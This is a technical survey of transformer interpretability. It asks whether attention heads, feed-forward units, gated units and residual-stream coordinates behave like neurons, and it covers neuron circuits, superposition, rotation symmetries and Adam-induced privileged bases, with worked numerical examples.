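BDH-GPU, the version that Kosowski and colleagues trained, stores its working memory in a short vector at each neuron instead of in synapses, so that it runs efficiently on graphics processors. They prove that every such model has a synaptic counterpart with the same number of neurons and the same behavior, apart from where layer normalization takes place. With their usual setting of $d = 256$, BDH-GPU has about $3 \times 256$ parameters per neuron, so a model with a billion parameters has roughly 1.3 million neurons.

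Kosowski and colleagues report that BDH-GPU matched GPT-2-type transformers on language and translation tasks when the models had the same training data and equal numbers of parameters, from 10 million to 1 billion. This suggests that, within this range, a model can do without softmax attention with little loss in performance. However, the comparison comes from BDH-GPU's developers, and the models were far smaller than leading language models, so it does not show that the design would keep up at larger scale.

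Kosowski and colleagues also report that the design is easier to interpret. Only about 5% of the entries in one of the model's main vectors are active at a time, and none are negative. Across several prompts, certain synapses grew stronger whenever the text dealt with a particular concept. The trained model stores vectors at neurons, so researchers derive the strength of such a synapse from the model's state. The finding is no less useful for this if the derived strengths predict what the model does. But it comes from an architecture with positive, sparse activations and linear attention, and GPT-2 was designed with neither.

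### Cortical columns as attention heads

In *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads*, Garavaglia and Giunti (2026) ask whether brain tissue could provide the two-input synapses of their earlier account. They use "pyramidal column" to mean a local circuit in the cortex built around pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells. They consider columns in regions of the posterior temporal lobe involved in language.

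The proposed circuit has three stages. Excitatory neurons in the first stage carry the query to the second. Inhibitory neurons act as the keys by contacting the ends of the query neurons' axons and reducing the neurotransmitter those axons release. A third group of first-stage neurons acts as the values. Their activity causes neurons in the third stage to grow new dendritic spines, small outgrowths that receive synapses. The second-stage neurons can then connect to these spines.

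Each mechanism has some support from studies of real neurons, but the circuit as a whole is a hypothesis. Garavaglia and Giunti leave open whether it exists and whether spines could form fast enough for language processing. They also give no biological version of softmax or of the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. A key can have negative components, which reverse the sign of the query's contribution, but an inhibitory contact of this kind only weakens a signal. Without extra neurons to represent signs, the circuit would compute something other than a dot product.

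The theory also predicts more nerve fibers from the temporal regions to the frontal regions than back, if the temporal regions contain all the attention heads and the frontal regions everything else. Signals would then cross from temporal to frontal once in every layer but return only between layers, which is one time fewer. With the usual dimensions, the ratio of fibers is $N$ to $N - 1$ for $N$ layers, so the difference would be 20% for six layers but only about 1% for 96. The theory does not specify how many layers the brain would have, so a small difference would be hard to interpret.

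Other work uses the term "column" more loosely. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) cites evidence that cortical areas carry out computations like those of an attention layer, but notes that researchers are still investigating how the brain selects which information reaches which columns. The model in *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) has "cortical columns" that contain RMSNorm, softmax attention and a mixture of experts. It adds a signal named after the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, to the queries. This design borrows the brain's layout but uses attention as a ready-made part rather than rebuilding it from neurons.

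### Reading the generated weights

If we accept two-input synapses as legitimate parts, interpreting an attention head unit by unit includes finding out what its generated weights mean. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* proposes tracing how a prompt produces these weights and how they affect later representations, and changing prompts in controlled ways to see which weights change. This program is sensible and avoids treating a high attention weight as a sufficient explanation of the output, but the paper does not carry it out.

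Individual key components are a doubtful place to start. Zucchet and colleagues point out that linear attention depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, so very different pairs of matrices can give the same function. The scores in GPT-2 have the same freedom. Let one head produce the query (2, 1) and the key (3, 1), with a dot product of 7. Let a second head have matrices that turn every query $(q_1, q_2)$ of the first into $(q_1 + q_2,\, q_2)$ and every key $(k_1, k_2)$ into $(k_1,\, k_2 - k_1)$. Its query is (3, 1), its key is (3, −2), and the dot product is again 7:

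$$(q_1 + q_2)k_1 + q_2(k_2 - k_1) = q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2.$$

The two heads give the same scores on every text, and with the same value and output matrices they also give the same outputs. But the second key component is 1 in one head and −2 in the other. In the reconstruction, this component is the weight of a connection, which would be excitatory in the first head and inhibitory in the second. We therefore can't infer what the head computes from the connection's sign. The scores and attention weights are the same in both heads, so they are better candidates for interpretation.

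The hidden units of a feed-forward layer do not have this freedom. If one mixes two of them before the ReLU, a later matrix generally cannot undo the change, because the ReLU has already set some of the mixed sums to zero. The architecture therefore singles out these units, and they also meet the strict definition of a neuron.

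## Feed-forward neurons and what they show when read one by one

In the 2017 model and in GPT-2, the feed-forward layer consists entirely of neurons in the strict sense. Papers often call it the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, an older name for a network of standard neurons. A "neuron" in a language model nearly always means one of this layer's hidden units, which is how *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines the term.

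### Why single hidden units can carry meaning

In the 2017 model, the layer computes

$$m = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Each row of $W_1$ holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, and the matching column of $W_2$ holds its outgoing weights.

Without the ReLU, one could mix the hidden units with any invertible matrix $R$ and undo the mixing in the next step, because $W_2 R^{-1} R\, W_1 = W_2 W_1$. The ReLU generally prevents this. For example, if two hidden neurons have the sums 3 and −1, they output 3 and 0. If we replace them with two units that compute half the sum and half the difference of 3 and −1, we get 1 and 2. Both are positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them. Undoing the mixing then gives 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 − 2 = −1 instead of the original 3 and 0, so the mixed layer computes a different function. One can still reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's incoming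 weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, but neither change affects which texts activate a given neuron.

A set of coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way is called a privileged basis. Such a basis makes it possible for single units to have a meaning but does not guarantee that they do. For example, the two neurons that mixed dogs with bicycles would still mix them if they had ReLUs.

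Feldhus and Kopf give the usual number of hidden units as four times the width of the residual stream. GPT-3's stream is 12,288 numbers wide, so each of its 96 layers has 49,152 of these neurons, and the model has about 4.7 million. Every neuron has 12,288 incoming and 12,288 outgoing weights, which makes

$$96 \times 49{,}152 \times 2 \times 12{,}288 \approx 116 \text{ billion}$$

weights, or about two thirds of the model's 174.6 billion parameters. Most of GPT-3's stored numbers are therefore synapses of feed-forward neurons. The steps that break the neuron description, such as the dot product of a query and a key or the division in softmax, have no stored numbers of their own, so a count of parameters gives them no weight at all.

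### Stored keys and values

If we leave out $b_2$, the layer's output is a sum with one term for each hidden neuron:

$$m = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(k_i \cdot x + b_i)\, v_i,$$

where $k_i$ is a row of $W_1$ and $v_i$ is a column of $W_2$. Geva and colleagues (2021) called these vectors keys and values, and described feed-forward layers as key-value memories. For example, let the input be (2, 1) and the biases zero. A neuron with the key (1, 0) and the value (0.5, 1) has an activation of 2 and adds (1, 2) to the stream. A second neuron, with the key (−1, 1), has a sum of −1 and adds nothing, whatever its value.

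The keys and values of a feed-forward layer stay the same after training, unlike those of an attention head. The layer's neurons also don't share a softmax, so any number of them can be active at once. If no key matches the input, the layer adds only its bias, without needing a sink.

This reading suggests that each neuron's key determines which patterns in the text activate it, and its value determines which words it makes more likely. One can estimate the value's effect by multiplying $v_i$ by $W_u$, the matrix that produces the logits. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the work of Geva and colleagues as interpreting neurons as detectors of textual patterns that promote vocabulary items, and adds that the patterns differ with depth.

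The formula alone does not support this interpretation, because every network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can be written the same way. Researchers have to test each neuron to find out whether its key matches a pattern that people recognize. Multiplying a value by $W_u$ also leaves out the effects of later layers, so the estimate is more reliable near the end of the model than near the beginning.

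### Gated neurons

Many current models use a different feed-forward layer, in which each hidden unit multiplies two signals. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the formula for the version called SwiGLU, which Meta's Llama models use:

$$a = \text{Swish}(g)\, u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x.$$

Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies $g$ by the logistic function of $g$. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which replaces Swish with GELU. If $g$ is 2 and $u$ is 3, Swish gives 1.76 and the unit outputs 5.28. If $g$ is still 2 but $u$ is −3, the output is −5.28, whereas a ReLU neuron can never output a negative number. If $g$ is −2, the gate is nearly closed, and a $u$ of 3 produces only −0.72.

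No neuron under the strict definition can compute a gated unit's output if $g$ and $u$ can vary independently. Suppose the output were $f(w_1 g + w_2 u + b)$. When $g$ is 0, the gated unit outputs 0, so $f(w_2 u + b)$ must be 0 for every $u$. If $w_2$ is not zero, then $w_2 u + b$ takes every real value as $u$ varies, so $f$ is 0 everywhere. If $w_2$ is zero, the output doesn't depend on $u$. Both cases are impossible, because a gated unit's output is not always 0 and does depend on $u$.

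Gating departs less from the ordinary neuron than attention does. The two signals it multiplies come from the same token position, and each is the output of an ordinary neuron, so only the multiplication is new. But a gated unit has three weight vectors to interpret instead of two. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* sorts units into six classes by how these vectors align. "Depletion neurons", for example, remove from the residual stream the direction that their own gate vector points in.

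When its output is large, a gated unit behaves roughly like two simpler ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that such a unit is then close to a plain product of $g$ and $u$, since Swish hardly changes large positive numbers. And

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right],$$

so a large positive output goes with a large $g + u$, and a large negative output with a large $g - u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. This is an approximation. With $g = 3$ and $u = 3$ the output is 8.57, while with $g = 5$ and $u = 1$ it is 4.97, although $g + u$ is 6 both times.

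Papers still call these units neurons, and the architecture singles them out just as it does ReLU units. The rest of this section also calls them neurons.

### Automated explanations

A model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many for people to read the activating texts for all of them. Bills and colleagues (2023) automated this work with GPT-4. For each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, they prompted GPT-4 with texts that strongly activated the neuron and had it write a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

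A second language model, the simulator, receives the explanation and a new text and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose the real activations at four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 1, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.99. If the real activation at the second token were also 8, for a reason the explanation leaves out, the correlation would drop to 0.57.

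According to Feldhus and Kopf, only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. A low score has several possible causes, though this figure is often treated as a reason to give up on neurons. The things a neuron responds to may be unrelated, GPT-4 may have missed what they have in common, or the simulator may have applied a correct explanation badly. Feldhus and Kopf mention that language models tend to write explanations that are too broad, and that reducing activations to a scale from 0 to 10 loses detail. The result is therefore better evidence of what GPT-4 could explain in 2023 than of how many neurons have a function that can be described.

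Other researchers have had more success interpreting particular kinds of neurons. The findings Shilov and colleagues list include neurons that detect a single token or a short sequence of tokens, neurons that regulate how confident a prediction is, and families of neurons that recur across independently trained GPT-2 models.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the layer represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly.

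Suppose two neurons represent three features. French text produces the activations (1, 0), legal text produces (0, 1) and text about baseball produces (0.6, 0.8). A later part of the model can detect a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and checking whether the result exceeds 0.9.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French score | Legal score | Baseball score |
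|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Legal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Baseball | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| French and legal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The threshold gives the right answer when only one feature is present. It wrongly detects baseball in a text that is both French and legal, because the text's baseball score is 1.4. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most texts, because sparse features rarely occur together. Small networks learn such arrangements when the features they need are sparse in the training data.

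Both neurons in the example are polysemantic, since each responds to baseball and to something else. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The network with dogs and bicycles had two features and two neurons, so each feature could have had its own neuron, but the network still mixed them.

A neuron may look polysemantic only because the researcher doesn't recognize the concept it tracks. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a model's concepts need not be ones that people already have. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics might look at a direction that tracks the entropy of a system and see only unrelated examples. Hinton's point about the choice of language applies here too. The idea that a neuron tracks an unfamiliar concept becomes a useful hypothesis once someone names the concept and uses it to predict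 which new texts will activate the neuron.

Many researchers have responded to polysemanticity by replacing the neurons. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still describes feed-forward neurons as "densely entangled and polysemantic" and calls a fitted replacement network the dominant remedy. The two main kinds are the sparse autoencoder and the transcoder. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a vector from a few features in a long list, while a transcoder learns to imitate a whole feed-forward layer using similarly sparse units.

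Shabalin and Piotrowski compared such learned features with the original neurons, using an automated test of how well one can tell apart the texts that activate different units. For the texts with the highest activations, neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features. When the texts came from the full range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores. The small example shows how this can happen. Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 for French but only 0.6 for baseball, so a researcher who read only its top examples would miss the second meaning.

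In late layers, many transcoder features are near-copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders, for models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, and looked for features whose incoming and outgoing weights both closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers of the Gemma models, these features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They were also more likely than other features to reappear when training started from different random numbers. For a transcoder with 65,000 features, about 13,000 reappeared in a second run, and 9,600 of those matched neurons. Because the other features were less stable, some of them may be products of the training procedure.

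Neurons did much worse than transcoder features at representing particular two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 phrases and found the best neuron and the best transcoder feature for each. The transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the share for neurons was close to zero. The share for neurons was 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in the layer they studied, which had no "red" neuron. Transcoder features that mixed two to four neurons had a cleaner meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary evidence that some polysemanticity is real.

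### A circuit of about 100 neurons

A neuron might respond to a recognizable pattern and still have little effect on what the model does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore started from a behavior and asked how many neurons are needed to produce it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a standard test of subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The score $M$ is the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the wrong one.

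They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this score, kept the top ones as the circuit, and set all other neurons to their average activations. Faithfulness measures how much of the neurons' contribution survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M(\text{circuit kept}) - M(\text{all neurons ablated})}{M(\text{intact}) - M(\text{all neurons ablated})}$$

If the intact model scores 4, the model with all neurons ablated scores 0, and the circuit alone scores 3.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else, so a good circuit has completeness near 0.

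About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and with about 200 both measures were nearly perfect. These circuits were as small as equally faithful circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of different neurons may be lower.

Earlier comparisons had favored sparse autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices. One was to treat the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output, $m$, as the neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations. Nothing singles out the coordinates of $m$, and circuits made from them were about 100 times as large as circuits made from hidden activations. This is good experimental support for the argument from the ReLU, and it carries over to gated units.

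The other choice was how to rank neurons. Arora and colleagues used relevance patching (RelP), which estimates a neuron's effect from a simplified copy of the model. The copy fixes the attention weights, the divisors in normalization and the logistic factor in Swish at their values on one particular text. Freezing these values turns the steps that use them into layers of linear neurons. The copy still has to multiply two factors in each gated unit. If the factors are 2 and 3, the usual calculation credits each with the full product of 6, for a total of 12, so RelP halves both credits. In effect, RelP turns the transformer into a network of neurons with fixed weights that is valid for that one text, and ranks the neurons in that network.

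A neuron can also affect the output by changing where a later head attends. RelP leaves out this effect because it freezes the attention weights, so its estimate can even have the wrong sign. In the head with one number per position, for example, raising $x_1$ lowered the output although its attention weight was positive. The final tests include the effect, because Arora and colleagues ran them on the original model, where each head computes its attention weights afresh. A bad ranking would therefore have shown up as low faithfulness in those tests.

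But the same tests ablated only neurons and left every attention head in place, even in the baseline with "all neurons ablated". About 100 neurons can therefore stand in for all the neurons when all the heads are working, but they could not do the task by themselves. In "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to choose the verb at "cars", three words after the noun that decides the verb's form. A feed-forward neuron at "cars" receives only the vector at that position, so some head must have brought information about "secretaries" there. A list of neurons doesn't show which heads brought it or how they found the right noun instead of the nearer one.

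The connections among the neurons are also less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness.

In a second study, they traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. To interpret them, Arora and colleagues used explanations from a 2024 automatic method, which writes 20 candidates for each neuron and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. They picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful explanations and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", saying a capital, and saying "Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing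 the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

One neuron in layer 23 had an effect across the whole set of 50 questions. Changing its activation was enough to make the model answer most of them with the state instead of the capital. This is about as close as a language model comes to the classical idea of a neuron with a specific function. However, Arora and colleagues selected the 23 neurons in the diagram by hand because the explanations for those neurons made sense, so we can infer little about the other 234 from how tidy the diagram is.

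### Communities of neurons

Shilov and colleagues reversed the procedure and looked for groups of neurons without choosing a behavior first. For each of ten million texts, they took the most probable next token $\hat{y}$ and scored every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B at the last position by

$$\left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|,$$

its activation $h$ times the sensitivity of the prediction to that activation. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and had an algorithm divide the resulting graph into communities.

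They then tested the communities on new texts by removing neurons, which means setting their activations to zero. They measured the effect with the KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. A community passes on a given text if removing it raises the divergence to at least 0.7, while removing all the other neurons in the same layers leaves the divergence at 0.2 or less. Removing all the neurons in those layers must also noticeably change the probabilities. In every test, they left in place a few "always on" neurons, which rank near the top for a large share of all texts.

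One community of six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 texts ending in "an". The intact model gave its top word an average probability of 0.57.

| Neurons removed in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six in the community | 4.99 | 0.42 |
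| All except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The six layers contain 86,016 neurons at each position, and keeping only ten of them nearly preserved the prediction. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect, but removing only the six in the community did more damage than removing almost all the neurons. This is probably because the remaining neurons pushed the prediction toward other words once the six no longer counteracted them.

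These six neurons would have been easy to miss one at a time. On 100 texts where the community passed, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of its members, with the other neurons in the six layers removed. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six members and 4.56 with none. With only the layer 14 neuron it was 0.68, so that neuron seems to be the most important. Yet removing any single member from the full group, even that one, left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting.

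The other neurons in a community can't always compensate for the loss of one. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Other communities have equally recognizable functions. The table gives the model's top prediction and its probability before and after the community's removal.

| Function | Neurons | End of the text | Intact | Community removed |
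|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | are (1.00) | is (0.65) |
| Add the ending to an ordinal number | 21 | "Last updated date: 22" | nd (1.00) | th (0.99) |
| Complete "each other" | 6 | "come together to help" | each (0.81) | their (0.67) |
| Add | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three (0.88) | four (0.65) |
| Multiply | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (1.00) | 43 (0.51) |

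How much of the model works this way is less clear. With communities of up to 128 neurons, 10.3% of new texts had at least one layer whose contribution a community could account for. For 3.3% of texts, a single community covered at least twelve layers. Shilov and colleagues tried many groups and layers, which explains some of this success. In a smaller comparison, communities with shuffled members still covered 2.9% of texts, compared with 9.9% for the real communities.

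The behaviors are also mostly simple. When a language model sorted the communities by function, 42% completed common phrases and 20% made particular words less or more likely, while fewer than 4% involved retrieving facts, copying or calculating. The remaining texts may depend on larger or more diffuse groups of neurons, but Shilov and colleagues caution that their method may also have missed small groups, for example because the relevant texts were too rare.

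Shilov and colleagues removed feed-forward neurons only at the last position and only in the layers under test. All attention heads kept working in these tests too, as did the neurons at earlier positions and in other layers. For the six neurons behind "an", this matters little for the vowel, because "an" is the last token and its vector is already at the right position. But in "Diagnostic services play an", the choice of "essential" over other words that start with a vowel depends on the earlier words, which can influence the prediction only through attention.

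The community for copying depends even more on attention. In a text about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", removing seven neurons changed the predicted word from "Delta" to "location". The neurons are therefore necessary for the copy, but they receive nothing directly from the position of the filename. Shilov and colleagues suggest that they work alongside attention heads that copy from context, but did not test this interaction.

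## The residual stream and whether its coordinates mean anything

Feed-forward neurons and attention heads take their input from the residual stream. Some papers call each number in the stream a neuron too. This is right under the strict definition, since a residual addition is a layer of linear neurons.

The nonlinearity in a feed-forward layer singles out its hidden units, but the coordinates of the residual stream have no nonlinearity of their own. Layers read the stream through matrices such as $W_q$ and $W_1$, whose rows take weighted sums of all the coordinates, and write to it through $W_o$ and $W_2$, whose columns can add to all of them. A layer can therefore use a diagonal direction in the stream as easily as one along a coordinate axis.

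### The rotation argument

Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which means that $Q^\top Q = I$. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. (Papers on this subject call both operations rotations.) Take a transformer that uses RMSNorm without stored scales, and multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$ and every matrix that reads from it by $Q^\top$:

$$W_e' = QW_e, \quad W_o' = QW_o, \quad W_2' = QW_2,$$
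$$W_q' = W_qQ^\top, \quad W_k' = W_kQ^\top, \quad W_v' = W_vQ^\top, \quad W_1' = W_1Q^\top, \quad W_u' = W_uQ^\top.$$

Added position vectors and the biases $b_o$ and $b_2$ also write to the stream, so $Q$ multiplies them too. The new model gives the same output as the old one:

1. The embedding step produces $Qx$ where the old model had $x$.
2. RMSNorm divides by a number that depends only on the vector's length, so it turns $Qx$ into $Q\hat{x}$.
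3. A layer that reads this vector computes $W_1 Q^\top Q \hat{x} = W_1 \hat{x}$. Its hidden units get the same sums as before, and so do the queries, keys and values of an attention layer.
4. The layer then writes $Qm$ where the old model wrote $m$, and the stream becomes $Qx + Qm = Q(x + m)$.
5. After the last layer, the logits are $W_u Q^\top Q \hat{x} = W_u \hat{x}$.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this. Without normalization, $Q$ could be any invertible matrix, but RMSNorm limits it to matrices that preserve length.

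Real models need some preparation first. RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by its own stored scale $\gamma_i$, and this operation does depend on the axes. But the scales can move into the next matrix, because $W_1(\gamma \odot z) = (W_1\,\text{diag}(\gamma))\,z$. Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, which, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Every layer discards the mean when it reads the stream, so nothing changes if the layers never write it. One therefore multiplies the writing matrices by

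$$M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

which subtracts the mean in advance, and moves the stored offset $\beta$ into the biases of the reading layers. What remains is a model with plain RMSNorm.

A stream with two coordinates shows the whole procedure. Let the stream be (7, 1) and the stored scales (1, 2). A hidden ReLU neuron has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (2, 0). Folding in the scales changes the incoming weights to (1, −2). For the rotation, take

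$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Step | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (7, 1) | (5.66, 4.24) |
| Stream divided by its root mean square, 5 | (1.4, 0.2) | (1.13, 0.85) |
| Incoming weights | (1, −2) | (−0.71, 2.12) |
| Neuron's activation | 1 | 1 |
| Outgoing weights | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| New stream | (9, 1) | (7.07, 5.66) |

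Multiplying (9, 1) by $Q$ gives (7.07, 5.66), so the two models still agree. If we had rotated the model but left the scales in the normalization, the neuron's activation would have been 2.4.

The second coordinate inhibits the neuron in the original model and excites it in the rotated one, although both models compute the same function and the neuron's activation is 1 in both. The rotation therefore invalidates statements about a coordinate of the stream but not statements about the hidden neuron.

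### Rotating real models

Engineers use this freedom to reduce the compute needed to run models. SliceGPT rotates the stream so that most of its variation falls on the first few axes, then deletes the last ones. Ashkboos and colleagues used it to remove up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples. The small loss comes from the deletion, since the rotation alone doesn't change the model's output.

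Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, rotate models for a different reason, which is to store every number in 4 bits. Four bits allow only 16 values. If one coordinate reaches 100 and the rest are near 1, 16 evenly spaced values from −100 to 100 are about 13 apart, so the small numbers become indistinguishable. Such outliers are common, and *QUIK* (2023) reports that some coordinates are up to 100 times as large as others. A rotation spreads an outlier over all the coordinates, just as (7, 1) became (5.66, 4.24) in the small example. After rotation and rounding, Llama 2 70B kept 99% of its performance. *GLF-Q* (2026) applies the same rotation to transformers that process images.

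### The same freedom inside a head

Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product $W_q^\top W_k$, which is why two heads with different keys gave identical scores in an earlier example. For any invertible matrix $A$, one can replace $W_q$ with $AW_q$ and $W_k$ with $(A^\top)^{-1}W_k$, because

$$(AW_q)^\top (A^\top)^{-1} W_k = W_q^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1} W_k = W_q^\top W_k.$$

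The query and key biases change in the same way as their matrices. The values can be transformed similarly, by replacing $W_v$ with $BW_v$ and the head's output matrix $W_o$ with $W_oB^{-1}$. The weighted sum over positions multiplies each value vector by a single number, so $B^{-1}$ still cancels $B$. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) combines the two kinds of transformation, rotating the stream and, separately, the queries and keys of each layer.

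Rotary position encoding allows far fewer such replacements, because it applies a rotation between $W_q^\top$ and $W_k$. If $R$ is the rotation for the distance between two tokens, the score depends on $W_q^\top R\, W_k$, and a replacement must satisfy $A^\top R\,(A^\top)^{-1} = R$ for every distance. Each pair of components turns at its own speed, so $A$ cannot mix different pairs, and within a pair it can only rotate and rescale. For queries of 128 numbers, $A$ has 128 free numbers instead of 128 × 128 = 16,384.

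The two heads from the earlier example no longer always give the same score under rotary encoding. One has the query (2, 1) and the key (3, 1), and the other has (3, 1) and (3, −2). Both score 7, before the usual scaling, when the tokens share a position. If the key's token comes one step earlier and each step turns the pair by 90 degrees, the scores are −1 and −9. Rotary encoding thus makes the pairs of query and key components distinguishable, which they are not in GPT-2. Because of the same restriction, QuaRot has to rotate the queries and keys of such models while the model runs, instead of building the rotation into the stored matrices. The values can still be put in any basis, because rotary encoding isn't applied to them.

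### What training does to the axes

The rotation argument shows that many models with different coordinates compute the same function, but not that training is equally likely to produce each of them. The rule that updates the weights during training may treat the axes differently from other directions. A basis can therefore be privileged because of training or because of the architecture, as in a feed-forward layer.

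*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) follows up on Tim Dettmers's finding that a few coordinates of large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. If a feature pointed in a random direction, each of $d$ coordinates would carry only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size, or about 1/36 in the paper's 200-million-parameter model, whose stream is 1,280 numbers wide. Yet a typical layer of that model had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in the test texts.

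Kurtosis measures the effect without requiring a threshold. It grows when a few values lie far from the rest. The coordinates of a random direction behave like samples from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The trained model's stream had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors.

They then tested possible causes of the outliers. Replacing layer normalization with a version that has no preferred axes did not remove them. Limited numerical precision was another candidate, since computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes. But rotating the trained model changed its prediction loss by less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds.

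The most informative test trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one model, all layers shared the same rotation. In another, each reading or writing step had its own. Both learned as well as the original, so transformers don't need privileged axes to perform well. With the shared rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for computation. With separate rotations, they nearly disappeared altogether. The outliers therefore seem to develop when many layers use the same axes.

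This left the Adam optimizer as the most likely cause. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients (the directions in which the error rises fastest) into changes to the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam divides each weight's change by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its first step moves every weight by about the same amount.

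Suppose two weights have the gradient (4, 1). Leaving out the learning rate, Adam's first step is (−1, −1). In the coordinates given by the matrix $Q$ above, the gradient becomes (3.54, 2.12). Adam again steps by (−1, −1), but this step is (−1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. The two runs therefore differ after one step, even though they began with the same model and data. SGD would have moved the weights by (−4, −1) in the original coordinates in both cases.

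Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested whether Adam was responsible, which Elhage and colleagues had not claimed to prove. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which also averages over past gradients. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. Both models reached the same loss, though SGD took about 16 times as many steps. This is strong evidence that Adam is responsible in small models, but the extra training SGD needs makes the comparison hard to repeat at the size of a modern language model.

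*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) found the same dependence inside attention heads. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition. The models in each pair initially computed the same function, but one had rotated queries and keys. With SGD, they remained equivalent apart from rounding error. With Adam, they began to differ at the first step, and by the end of training their products $W_q^\top W_k$ differed by 56%. A version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all the weights kept the pairs equivalent, which suggests that the separate scaling of each weight is the cause.

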